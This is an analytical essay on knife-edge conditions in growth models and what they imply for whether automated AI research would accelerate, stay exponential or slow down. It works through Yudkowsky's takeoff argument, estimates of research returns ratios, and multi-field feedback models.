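Growiec noted that his first theorem needs the chosen pattern to determine a unique path from any starting point. Slower-than-exponential growth can violate this if the starting level is zero. For example, the equation dX/dt = a√X allows X to stay at zero for any length of time and then start growing. In *On knife-edge conditions with unbounded growth*, Bugajewski and Maćkowiak (2015) called the available results unclear and incorrect, and set out to give the theory consistent foundations. Their main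 result is that knife-edge conditions are present whenever the desired pattern requires or implies unbounded growth. This covers exponential and regular growth, but not logistic growth, which is bounded. The determinant condition for steady growth is more secure, because anyone can check it by hand in the power-law models that economists mostly use.

### What survives

The curve for p = 0.9 needs p to be exactly 0.9, just as exponential growth needs p to be exactly one. Someone who rejects exponential growth for that reason therefore cannot recommend the p = 0.9 curve as more robust. The same applies to the curve for p = 1.1 and to a logistic curve with its precise shape.

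But people who forecast slowing growth usually don't claim to know the exact curve. Within the power-law family, "accelerating" and "slowing" each cover a range of exponents, while "constant" covers only the point between them. If the exponent is 1.1, an error of 0.05 in either direction changes the date of the singularity but growth still accelerates, whereas if the exponent is exactly 1, any error changes the kind of growth. Growiec's 2010 theorems don't remove this asymmetry, because it concerns kinds of growth and his first theorem concerns exact paths.

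The asymmetry depends on the choice of family. In the example with dX/dt = 0.1√X plus or minus a percentage of X, every positive percentage gives long-run exponential growth, and only zero gives unlimited growth at an ever-falling rate, so the slowing case is the knife-edge. Similarly, in Jones's model with population growing at rate n, any positive n gives exponential growth of ideas and only n = 0 gives regular growth. Groth notes that, in general, what looks like a knife-edge depends on the class of functions the modeller allows. He thinks the power-law class is reasonable because it is convenient and covers a broad range of possibilities.

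Both of these reversed examples include a linear term and let only its coefficient vary. If its exponent could vary too, the old knife-edge would return. The dispute is then about whether there is a reason for the linear term, and that reason has to come from outside the mathematics. Economists sometimes dismiss the whole criticism because every model of balanced growth needs a linear equation somewhere. Groth replies that some linear equations are easier to defend than others. In models with a non-renewable resource, for example, the linear equation can follow from accounting definitions alone. The stock of oil falls by the amount extracted, so if people extract a constant fraction each year, the decline is exactly proportional to the stock. No one needs to estimate that exponent, although the constant fraction is still an assumption about behaviour.

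This is also why an empty interior is different from a low probability. The definition describes the shape of a set, not how likely the world is to be in it. A single value can be very likely if something produces it. For example, nobody considers the exponent of two in Newton's law of gravity an improbable accident, because in three-dimensional space an influence that spreads evenly outwards weakens with the square of distance. Even a number drawn at random can have a substantial chance of landing in a set with an empty interior. Mathematicians can construct a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that contains no unbroken interval, and so has an empty interior, but has a total length of one half. A number drawn at random from that range would land in the set half the time. To conclude that a single value such as p = 1 is unlikely because it is a knife-edge case, we need the assumption noted earlier,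 that the exponent is in effect drawn at random from a continuous range.

Growiec offered three ways economists could respond to his results, but did not choose among them. They could decide that the infinite future is irrelevant and study only finite periods, which Temple (2003) seemed to him to prefer in *The Long‐Run implications of Growth Theories*. They could accept that exact conditions are unavoidable and judge models by another standard, such as which makes weaker assumptions or fits the data better. Or they could decide that models should not be designed to reproduce a pattern in the national statistics, and build them from evidence about individual firms and people instead. He added that knife-edge conditions at least show what drives growth in a model and which disturbances would threaten it.

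The problem is smaller over a finite period, especially when growth is slow, as in the earlier comparison of 2% and 20% annual growth. But Growiec remarks that nobody knows whether the divergence will appear in 5 years or 555.

Groth warns that even at ordinary growth rates the approximation can fail sooner than economists usually believe. He compares two versions of a standard model in which firms learn by investing. The learning parameter is 0.8 in the first version and, for convenience, exactly 1 in the second. In both, the subsidy on capital rises from 40% to 56%. With standard values for the other parameters, the second version can have twice as much capital relative to labour as the first after 60 or 70 years.

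## The argument that self-improving AI will speed up or slow down

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a knife-edge argument about machines that do AI research. He started with simple and compound interest. The total interest paid to a bond's owner grows linearly if the owner spends it, but exponentially if the owner uses it to buy more bonds. Yudkowsky compared an AI that rewrites its own algorithms to the owner who buys more bonds, because each improvement would make the AI better at improving itself. He thought human engineers were more like the owner who spends the interest, because their inventions had not changed their brains.

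When a process feeds back into itself like this, he wrote, "it should either peter out rapidly" or run away. Anything in between would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he thought unlikely. He called this gap the soft takeoff keyhole. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. A hard takeoff is very fast, and a soft one is gradual. The argument usually goes by the title of a wiki page that collects his statements of it, *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*.

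Yudkowsky's example was Moore's Law. Computer chips had improved exponentially for decades while human engineers designed them, and he thought it would be odd if the curve kept that shape once the improving computers were doing the research. Ord retells an extreme case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If digital researchers keep Moore's Law going, each doubling of chip speed also doubles their speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is growth with p = 2. It assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, whereas chip makers have needed more and more for each one.

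Yudkowsky expected AI to run away because of evidence from evolution, since the narrowness of the steady-growth case does not by itself favour speeding up over slowing down. He argued that steady natural selection had improved the brains of human ancestors at a roughly constant or rising pace, so he saw no sign that better minds become steeply harder to build. A sceptic can use the same knife-edge to argue for a slowdown. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* concludes from the AK model that diminishing returns eventually set in if the exponent on capital is even slightly below one.

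### Steady growth can be fast or slow

Yudkowsky had also said that nobody could calculate the path of a hard takeoff, because real life would include too many jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls. A commenter replied that this was a reason to say "I don't know", and that someone who cannot predict the path should not call one outcome unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that predicting a path and judging how likely an outcome is are different problems. Predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is hard, but estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth is much easier.

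This reply is fair but incomplete. A target is hard to hit only if it is small compared with the spread of possible paths. Astronomers can calculate both for an asteroid, but Yudkowsky did not give a width for his keyhole or a range of plausible exponents.

Another commenter pointed to the equation for compound interest, dy/dt = my. Because the constant m can take any value, the commenter saw no special value and no line between fast and slow, and asked why nobody was estimating m. The commenter is right that exponential growth can have any rate. But the special value is the exponent on y, which is one in this equation whatever the value of m.

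The two had been arguing about different things, and Yudkowsky's wording encouraged the confusion. He restated his claim as a prediction about speed, saying that AI would miss "the human timescale keyhole" by being either so slow that it was stuck or too fast for people to follow. The knife-edge result is about whether the growth rate changes, and growth at a constant rate can still be far too fast for people to follow.

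Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses the first nuclear reactor as an illustration. In December 1942, each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If all of them had emerged at once, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth is exponential in both cases, because neutrons act independently and twice as many cause twice as many fissions, but it is 1,200 times faster without the delay.

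The number 1.0006 is a value of what physicists call k, which is easy to confuse with p. A reactor's neutron count dies away if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one, but p is one in both cases. Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor for the return on investing intelligence in more intelligence. He calls the result an intelligence fizzle if k is below one, combustion if it is slightly above one, and an explosion if it is far above one. In the combustion scenario, the growth rate of the world economy rises gradually as AI takes over more of the work. He cites a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy would then double every month to every year. Growth could hold steady at such a rate and still be too fast to call soft.

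Growth can be fast even while it is slowing. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine AI software that first doubles in three days, with each later doubling taking about 8% longer than the one before. It would still double some 30 times in the first year, compared with about six times a year when they wrote. The second year would bring about one and a half years' worth of ordinary progress, and the third about one. Ord similarly points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, society would face a decade of progress every year.

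In the power-law model, progress with an exponent below one continues without limit, but at a falling percentage rate. Yudkowsky (2013) describes a much more severe fizzle, in which an AI that puts in an amount of work w gets back only log(w). Reinvesting that gain gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so the process has nearly stopped after one round of reinvestment.

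### From human researchers to AI labour

Recent work replaces the bond with a research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop with two parts: better AI systems enlarge the effective workforce for AI research, and that workforce builds still better systems. To turn this into an equation, modellers put L = CA, the labour that AI supplies on a fixed stock of hardware, into the idea production function:

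dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = (δC^λ) A^(1 + λ − β)

Since δC^λ is constant, this gives p = 1 + λ − β, as before.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent would have been 1 − β. Automation raises it by λ, but not necessarily past one. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.7, for example, the exponent rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and growth still slows. Doubling the amount of hardware, C, multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ at any given level of A but does not change the exponent p.

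Yudkowsky's 2008 shortcut puts the boundary between speeding up and slowing down in nearly the same place. He took the formula for a constant researcher's progress over time, replaced time with the researcher's own level, and used the result as the rate of progress. Progress along y = t² becomes dy/dt = y², and straight-line progress becomes dy/dt = y. Steady exponential growth is therefore the case where an unimproved researcher would make straight-line progress. In the idea production function, a fixed team makes straight-line progress if β is one. With no duplication (λ = 1), p is then also one. For other values of β, the shortcut gives a different exponent from p, but both fall on the same side of one.

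The derivation also answers an argument for steady growth that Yudkowsky sets out in 2013 and attributes, loosely, to Hanson. World economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades, so the return on reinvested intelligence must have been close to one, and a change from carbon to silicon gives no reason to expect anything else. But exponential growth under human researchers has two simple explanations in this model, and neither predicts an exponent of one after automation. If φ was one (so β was zero), a constant number of people could sustain exponential growth, and automation would raise the exponent to 1 + λ. If φ was lower and a growing number of researchers made up the difference, the exponential record reveals little about β, and p could fall on either side of one. This gives a more exact form to the remark about Moore's Law. (Models in which extra research effort spreads over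 ever more products are an exception.)

Ord notes that A in this equation measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming smarter. The bound applies only once AI can do all the research. Tadepalli objects that such models let quantity replace quality. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

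### Two quantities called r

Ord uses r for the feedback exponent, while Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, use it for the returns ratio, λ/β. Growth is steady at r = 1 in both papers, but any other value of r means something different in each.

Eth and Davidson introduce their version with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second doubling requires only three papers, and the requirement keeps rising by half each time, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. At the boundary between these cases, the requirement doubles each time, from two to four to eight papers. It then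 grows as fast as the workforce, so every doubling takes two months.

Outside the toy model, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research done doubles. If r is 0.7, each doubling of software takes 35% longer than the one before, and if r is 3, each takes 37% less time.

Tadepalli's analysis shows how to convert one quantity into the other. When A rises by 1%, its growth rate changes by β(r − 1)%, with r as the returns ratio. In terms of the feedback exponent, the same change is (p − 1)%. So

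p − 1 = β(r − 1)

Eth and Davidson calculate doubling times without accounting for duplication, which means λ = 1 and β = 1/r. Their r values of 0.7 and 3 then correspond to exponents p of about 0.57 and 1.67. An exponent of 3 would make growth far more explosive, since each doubling would take a quarter as long as the last. The model cannot produce it, because λ is at most 1 and β is above zero, so p stays below 2 however large r becomes.

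### The argument in four premises

Put together, the modern argument goes like this:

1. The loop follows dX/dt = aX^p, with the same exponent throughout.
2. Nothing fixes the exponent at one.
3. An exponent of exactly one is therefore improbable.
4. The exponent will miss one by enough to matter before progress reaches its limits.

If all four hold, AI progress driven by the loop alone will noticeably speed up or slow down.

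Most of these models assume a power law. Ord, who allows for other equations, says that results near the boundary look improbable mainly because of this choice. Even the power law's defenders expect it to hold only for a while. Eth and Davidson say the returns ratio must eventually fall to zero, since a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different algorithms.

The claim that nothing fixes the exponent is better supported. In the simple model, p equals one only if λ equals β, and there is no obvious reason why the parameter for duplicated work (λ) should match the one for the growing difficulty of ideas (β).

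Letting the AI economy build more hardware does not remove the coincidence. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, posted a proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had written at his request, to replace a faulty one in a paper he co-wrote in 2019. In that model, ideas raise output, output pays for capital such as computers, and capital helps to find ideas. The strength of the whole loop is

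γ = σ/(1 − α) × b/(1 − φ)

Here σ is the exponent on ideas in the production of goods, and α and b are the shares of tasks that machines do in production and in research. Growth rates settle at constant values if γ is one, and the economy reaches a singularity if γ is higher. This is the same two-variable condition as in Growiec's theorem. If α, b, φ and σ are all one half, γ is exactly one. If both machine shares then rise to 60%, γ rises to 1.5. An economy that is still automating would therefore tend to pass through the boundary at γ = 1, unless something else changed to keep it there.

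Eth and Davidson write that sustained exponential growth seems at first "implausible to the point of silliness", because r would have to be exactly one. They then suggest that people might hold it there by restraining AI when progress seems too fast and removing barriers when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

### How wide is the keyhole?

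The exponent p may be unlikely to equal exactly one, but a value close to one may make no practical difference. In the power-law model, the growth rate is proportional to X^(p − 1), so it changes slowly when p is close to one. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take if the first one takes a month. The returns ratios assume no duplication.

| p | Returns ratio | Ten doublings take | Growth rate afterwards |
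|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.7 | 53 months | one twentieth |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 14 months | half |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 1.11 | 7.5 months | double |
| 1.67 | 3 | 2.7 months | about 100 times |

In each of the middle three rows, AI improves a thousandfold in about a year, and someone living through any of them might well call the growth exponential. The same improvement takes more than four years in one of the outer rows and less than three months in the other.

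This provides the keyhole width that Yudkowsky's asteroid comparison needs. Suppose growth counts as roughly steady if its rate stays within a factor of two of its initial value until the technology reaches its limits. The exponent must then be within ln 2/ln R of one, where R is the total gain available.

| Total gain available | Exponents that give roughly steady growth |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.85 to 1.15 |
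| 1,000 times | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 1 million times | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| 1 trillion times | 0.975 to 1.025 |

The range of parameter values that gives roughly steady exponential growth narrows slowly as the room for improvement grows. Raising the possible gain from a thousandfold to a millionfold only halves that range.

Nobody knows how much room for improvement there is. For training, Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that a human brain performs 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs when they wrote used close to 10^26. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be about a hundredfold gain. They expect the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research to need much more training computation than those runs, which would leave a larger gap, and they see no reason to think the brain is the limit. If only a hundredfold gain is available,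 the range from 0.85 to 1.15 is hardly a knife-edge.

Jones made a similar point about the human economy, writing that an idea exponent of 0.95 cannot produce very different results from an exponent of one. He says the main difference is in the effect of policy, since a research subsidy raises the growth rate permanently when the exponent is one but only temporarily when it is just below one. For a self-improving AI, a feedback exponent of 0.95 would cut the growth rate by about 30% over a thousandfold gain and by half over a millionfold gain.

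This limits how much the fourth premise can support. Even a small deviation from the exact value that gives steady exponential growth changes the equation's long-run behavior. But a forecast that real AI progress will speed up or slow down needs a deviation that is large compared with the range of values where growth stays close to exponential. The width of that range depends on the total gain, not on how long the gain takes.

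### How likely is an exponent near one?

The chance of roughly steady growth also depends on which exponents seem plausible beforehand. Someone who considers every value between 0 and 2 equally likely gives zero probability to an exponent of exactly 1, but 10% to the range from 0.9 to 1.1, where growth stays roughly steady over a thousandfold gain. Over a trillionfold gain, the chance of roughly steady growth is 2.5%. These figures support calling roughly steady growth unlikely, but "vanishingly unlikely" applies only to an exponent of exactly 1.

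Someone else might assign some probability to p being exactly one, on top of the even spread. That would make sense if they thought some mechanism might keep growth steady. p would also be exactly one if AI researchers never duplicated each other's work (λ = 1) and a fixed team added the same amount to efficiency each year, however high efficiency already was (β = 1).

The case resembles Jones's population equation, in which twice as many people have twice as many children, but it has weaker support. A second family can raise children as the first did, whereas an AI workforce on fixed hardware can grow only by getting more work out of the same chips, and nothing suggests that each improvement will free up as much extra capacity as the last. β = 1 is the same as φ = 0, where Jones's two opposing effects cancel by coincidence, so it seems a poor reason for a large lump of probability.

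Evidence can raise the probability that the exponent is exactly one if that probability starts above zero. Suppose someone gives exactly one a 10% chance and spreads the other 90% evenly between 0 and 2. If researchers then measure the exponent at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1, the 10% rises to about 47%. A measurement of 1.2 would leave it at about 11%, and 1.3 would reduce it to 1%. Someone who started at zero would stay there, however precise the measurement.

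Growiec is therefore right that data can never exclude small deviations from one, but data can still help answer the question. A measurement of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.01 would raise the same 10% prior probability of exactly one to 90%, even though it would not rule out 1.001. The probability would rise because that measurement is much more likely if the true value is exactly one than if it could lie anywhere in the wide range of alternatives.

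The two people would nearly agree over a modest range of improvement. After the measurement of 1.0 with an error of 0.1, the one without a lump gives a 68% chance of roughly steady growth over a thousandfold gain, and the one with a lump gives 83%. Over a trillionfold gain, they differ much more, at 20% and 57%. Whether some mechanism holds the exponent at exactly one therefore matters mainly if AI has a great deal of room to improve.

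Real measurements are much less precise than these. Ord warns that if the estimates fall near the boundary, noise will make it extremely hard to tell whether growth will speed up or slow down. Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns ratio for AI efficiency is 1.07, very close to the boundary, but the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. With no duplication, that corresponds to feedback exponents from about −0.2 to 1.6. During a thousandfold gain, the growth rate would fall to less than a four-thousandth of its starting value at the low end of this range and rise more than sixtyfold at the high end.

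## What measured returns say, with one feedback loop and with several

To predict what happens when AI does all of its own research, we would want to measure the returns ratio λ/β in a laboratory that already works that way, but so far researchers can only estimate it from years in which people did most of the work. Their estimates fall on both sides of one, and none is precise enough to establish whether the true ratio is above or below it. Nearly all of the estimates also describe a single loop, in which software improves software, but some loops that would fade on their own can accelerate when they run together.

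### Estimating the ratio from human research

The method turns round Jones's formula for steady growth, in which ideas grow λ/β times as fast as research input:

λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

An algorithm's efficiency doubles when it needs half as much computation to reach the same performance. If efficiency doubles every nine months and research effort doubles every twelve, the returns ratio is 12/9, or about 1.3, meaning each doubling of effort has produced about 1.3 doublings of efficiency. If AI later supplies the effort, a doubling of efficiency adds more than enough labour to produce the next one.

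The formula assumes that efficiency grew steadily. If its growth was speeding up during the measured years, the result is too low, because research input was growing faster than needed to offset the rising difficulty of discovery. The formula also gives only the ratio, not β, which affects how quickly growth speeds up or slows down.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied a more careful statistical version of this in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), and most later work starts from their numbers. For computer vision, they measured research input by counting authors who had published on both vision and deep learning. Eth and Davidson report that the central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates were 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming, 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a logical formula can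 be true.

None of these figures measures exactly what the feedback loop depends on. The vision figure concerns the compute needed to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run it. OpenAI found that training and running efficiency improved at nearly the same pace in image recognition, doubling every 16 and 15 months respectively. The reinforcement learning figure concerns how much data a system needs. The other three come from fields, or from particular programs, that mostly did not use deep learning.

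Eth and Davidson also made a much cruder estimate for algorithms in general, which is the one they trust least. The median algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by roughly 7% a year, which gives a ratio of four. After allowing for improvements not included in the efficiency data, they guessed that the ratio for AI software was between 1 and 4. They lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where researchers get no additional hardware.

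### How 1.4 became 1.2

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also produces more capable AI (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other gains after training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
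| No larger hardware for which to invent new algorithms (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation, around 2030 | 1.2 |

The chain's final ratio is close to its starting value only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. For instance, the doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. With everything else unchanged, the final ratio would be 1.02 using the first factor and 1.5 using the second.

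They therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and treat equal percentage changes within it as equally likely. Measured this way, about 58% of the range lies above one, which gives their "60%" chance of acceleration. That figure expresses their uncertainty about the adjustments, not how often experiments found acceleration.

Their median assumptions also imply a feedback exponent very close to one. They let research input depend on both labour and computing power for experiments, each with an exponent of one half, and they set the duplication parameter at 0.6. A 1% larger AI workforce on fixed hardware then raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3%. A returns ratio of 1.2 requires β to be 0.25, so

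p = 1 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 1.05

Each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before, so the growth rate would rise by only about 40% over a thousandfold gain. The growth rate would have about a 35% chance of staying within a factor of two of its starting value over that gain, if we take the reported ranges for the returns ratio and the effect of extra labour at face value and if returns stayed constant. The chance was 10% for the even spread of exponents considered earlier.

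Yet Davidson and Houlden think it more likely than not that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year. Most of that gain comes from an initial jump in speed. They expect software progress to become about eight times faster when AI takes over the research, though they consider anything from 2 to 32 times possible. In their median case, acceleration adds little to this jump and does not last, because they assume that returns fall steadily as software approaches its limits. A ratio that starts at 1.2 falls to one after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits.

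### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the ratio for language models in two ways. The estimate based on counts of published papers had a 90% range entirely above one. But most people who train models at AI companies publish few papers or none, so Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate using figures from OpenAI for the years after ChatGPT's release.

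In those figures, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff numbers grew 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training grew threefold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Computing power accounted for about two thirds of research costs, so the growth of research input is a weighted average:

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

The returns ratio is therefore 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. The two methods put the same technology on opposite sides of the boundary.

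The 0.96 figure also applies only if computing power keeps growing along with the workforce. If it stops growing, only labour's third of the research input responds to better software, and the ratio falls to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill note that this correction puts all of their estimates below one. Davidson and Houlden's correction for the same problem is much smaller, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that laboratories could never run many more of them each year because the training runs kept growing. If they are right, growing computing power contributed less to past progress than the spending shares suggest. The size of the correction remains unsettled, and it affects the answer more than the choice between papers and staff numbers does.

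Another fault in the data is that ideas cross from one field to another, so no headcount matches the progress it is supposed to explain. For example, language models rely on residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network, and that idea owes much to computer vision. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed it. OpenAI's staff numbers similarly leave out the academics whose work OpenAI uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the ratio.

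Measurements of output are no better. For language models, researchers have only an average rate of improvement, so they have to assume that progress was steady, though reasoning models may have sped it up. Some earlier estimates put λ above one, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, and hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than λ or β alone.

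They think further statistical analysis of the same records will add little, and that experiments would add more. A company could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much each team discovers. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, since researchers who can learn from small runs need less hardware. The second test is expensive because it requires training runs at the largest scale, which few organisations can afford.

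### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues start from AI's present usefulness and split the strength of the same loop into three factors: the returns ratio, how much a gain in efficiency improves AI's capabilities, and how much an improvement in capabilities adds to research effort. If the product of the three is above one, progress in efficiency accelerates even if staff and hardware don't grow.

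Capabilities are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. A 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. With the returns ratio set at one, those 0.065 points must add 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point, for the loop to replace what it uses up.

The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Evidence from the time of the earlier model did not clearly show any speed-up in engineers' work. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.56. The true value is probably lower still, because people tend to overrate such gains and engineers' labour is only part of research effort.

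The 9% is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness to researchers was rising quickly, so the current value could be close to the threshold even though the average is well below it. As a made-up example, suppose the first eight points brought engineers a 1.3-fold speed-up and the next eight brought the rest. The recent figure would then be about 14% per point, nearly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues likewise conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun but could begin before long.

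The result depends even more on the returns ratio of one. They get that ratio by comparing threefold growth in efficiency with threefold growth in research effort, but they also list estimates that efficiency grows 3.5-fold or tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort still grew threefold, the ratio is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. Based on the same report from Anthropic's engineers, the loop would then be above the boundary, at 1.2.

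### Two loops that fade alone

Every estimate so far holds hardware fixed or treats its growth as coming from outside the model. But AI can also help design chips, and better chips can run more AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in each can speed up the others.

Two fields are enough to show how it works. Let S be the efficiency of software and H the performance of hardware, so that a given budget for chips supplies AI labour in proportion to S × H. In software research AI does a share f_S of the tasks, and in hardware research a share f_H. A constant number of people do the rest. With no duplication, the growth rates are

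g_S = a(SH)^(f_S) / S^(β_S)
g_H = b(SH)^(f_H) / H^(β_H)

If AI labour rises by 1%, software research speeds up by f_S%. Software can then improve by f_S/β_S% before the increasing difficulty of discovery slows its growth to the old rate. Hardware can likewise improve by f_H/β_H%.

Suppose both of these ratios are 0.6. If only software responds, 1% more AI labour leads to a further 0.6% increase in AI labour, then 0.36%, then 0.22%, and the effect dies away. The same happens if only hardware responds. But if both do, 1% more AI labour leads to 0.6% better software and 0.6% better hardware, which together make 1.2% more AI labour. The next round gives 1.44%, and the effect keeps growing.

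For larger networks, these numbers can be put in a table, or matrix, where each entry shows how much one field gains from a 1% improvement in another field or in itself. If the matrix is applied repeatedly, every field's gain is eventually multiplied by the same factor each round, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above one, slows if it is below one, and is steady only if it is exactly one. In the two-field case, all four entries are 0.6 and the largest eigenvalue is 1.2.

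When every field draws on the same pool of AI labour, the eigenvalue is simply the sum of the separate ratios, so the condition for acceleration is

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

If the sum equals one, the pair satisfies Growiec's determinant condition for steady growth. Steady growth is still a knife-edge case, but the condition applies to the loops combined, and none of them has to be close to one by itself.

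### How much automation it takes

Davidson and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for technology in the economy as a whole. The low value for hardware means that each doubling of effort in chip research has produced about five doublings of performance. In the wider economy, a doubling of research effort has produced about a third of a doubling in the level of technology.

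| What AI automates | Strength of the loops | Share needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| The same share everywhere | about 7.5f | 13% |

The last row includes an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output buys more chips. If spending on chips keeps pace with output, automating a share f of ordinary production adds f to the sum. Automating the same share of research into general technology adds f/3.1, or about 1.5 times that if other machinery also grows with output. The sum is then about 7.5f, which reaches one when f is 13%.

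Growth starts to accelerate once AI's share of research passes the threshold of 13% or 20%, but the acceleration is noticeable only at a much larger share. If AI does 21% of hardware research and nothing else, the feedback exponent for hardware is 1 + 0.21 − 0.2, or 1.01. Hardware that starts out improving 30% a year would then take over 300 years to reach its singularity. If AI did all of the hardware research, the exponent would be 1.8 and the singularity would come in about four years, not counting any delay in making the chips.

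The hardware figure is also doubtful. Eth and Davidson give a similar estimate for AI chips, about five doublings of performance per doubling of research spending. They warn that it may be too high, because it counts gains from larger factories and from practice in running them as gains from research. If β for hardware were 0.4 instead of 0.2, AI would have to automate 40% of hardware research alone, or 29% of hardware and software research together.

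The model also assumes that extra AI labour on the automated tasks keeps helping, however few people do the rest. When AI does 13% of the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour raises total research input by about 80%. Stronger bottlenecks would reduce this gain, but Davidson and colleagues find that the outcome stays the same if automation spreads fast enough.

### Why software lands on the line

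Full automation of software research alone puts the sum at one, the value that gives steady exponential growth. This happens because f cannot exceed one and β is assumed to be one, so it is not evidence that self-improving software tends towards steady growth. With a β of 0.8, the loop would accelerate once AI did more than 80% of the research, and with a β of 1.2, it would slow down even with everything automated. Estimates in this field are consistent with either value of β, and with values much further from one.

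Several of the results near one come from coarse rounding. Cunningham and colleagues get exactly one because they put both growth rates at "threefold a year". Their sources put the growth of computing power at 3.3-fold, which would make the ratio 0.92 if all research effort grew at that rate. They put staff growth at twofold to threefold, which would make the ratio as high as 1.6 if only staff counted. Tadepalli's central estimate is also near one, but its interval is wide. Unless some mechanism ties β to λ, a central estimate of one means only that the true ratio is unknown.

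Even if β for software were exactly one, growth would stay steady only while the hardware stood still. Setting f_S and β_S to one in the equation for software makes S cancel:

g_S = aSH/S = aH

The growth rate of software is then proportional to the performance of hardware. If chips become twice as good, software improves twice as fast, whether AI or people designed the chips. Additional loops can only raise the eigenvalue, because in this model better technology in one field never makes research in another less productive. Davidson and colleagues can therefore get a singularity within six years in a simulation where AI does all software research but only 5% of the work elsewhere. Automating 5% of hardware research raises the sum from 1 to 1.25.

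### Capital and ideas

Jones's loop strength for capital and ideas, γ = σ/(1 − α) × b/(1 − φ), has the same structure, with a product in place of a sum. Here α and b are the machines' shares of production and research tasks, and σ is the exponent on ideas in production. The first fraction is the percentage by which capital can rise in response to 1% more ideas before its growth falls back to the old rate. The second is the same measure for ideas in response to 1% more capital. Neither capital nor ideas can sustain its own growth alone, because α and φ are both below one, but each increases the other. A full round takes two steps, from ideas to capital and back to ideas, so its strength is the product of the two fractions. The largest eigenvalue, which measures growth per step, is the square root of γ, so it passes one exactly when γ does.

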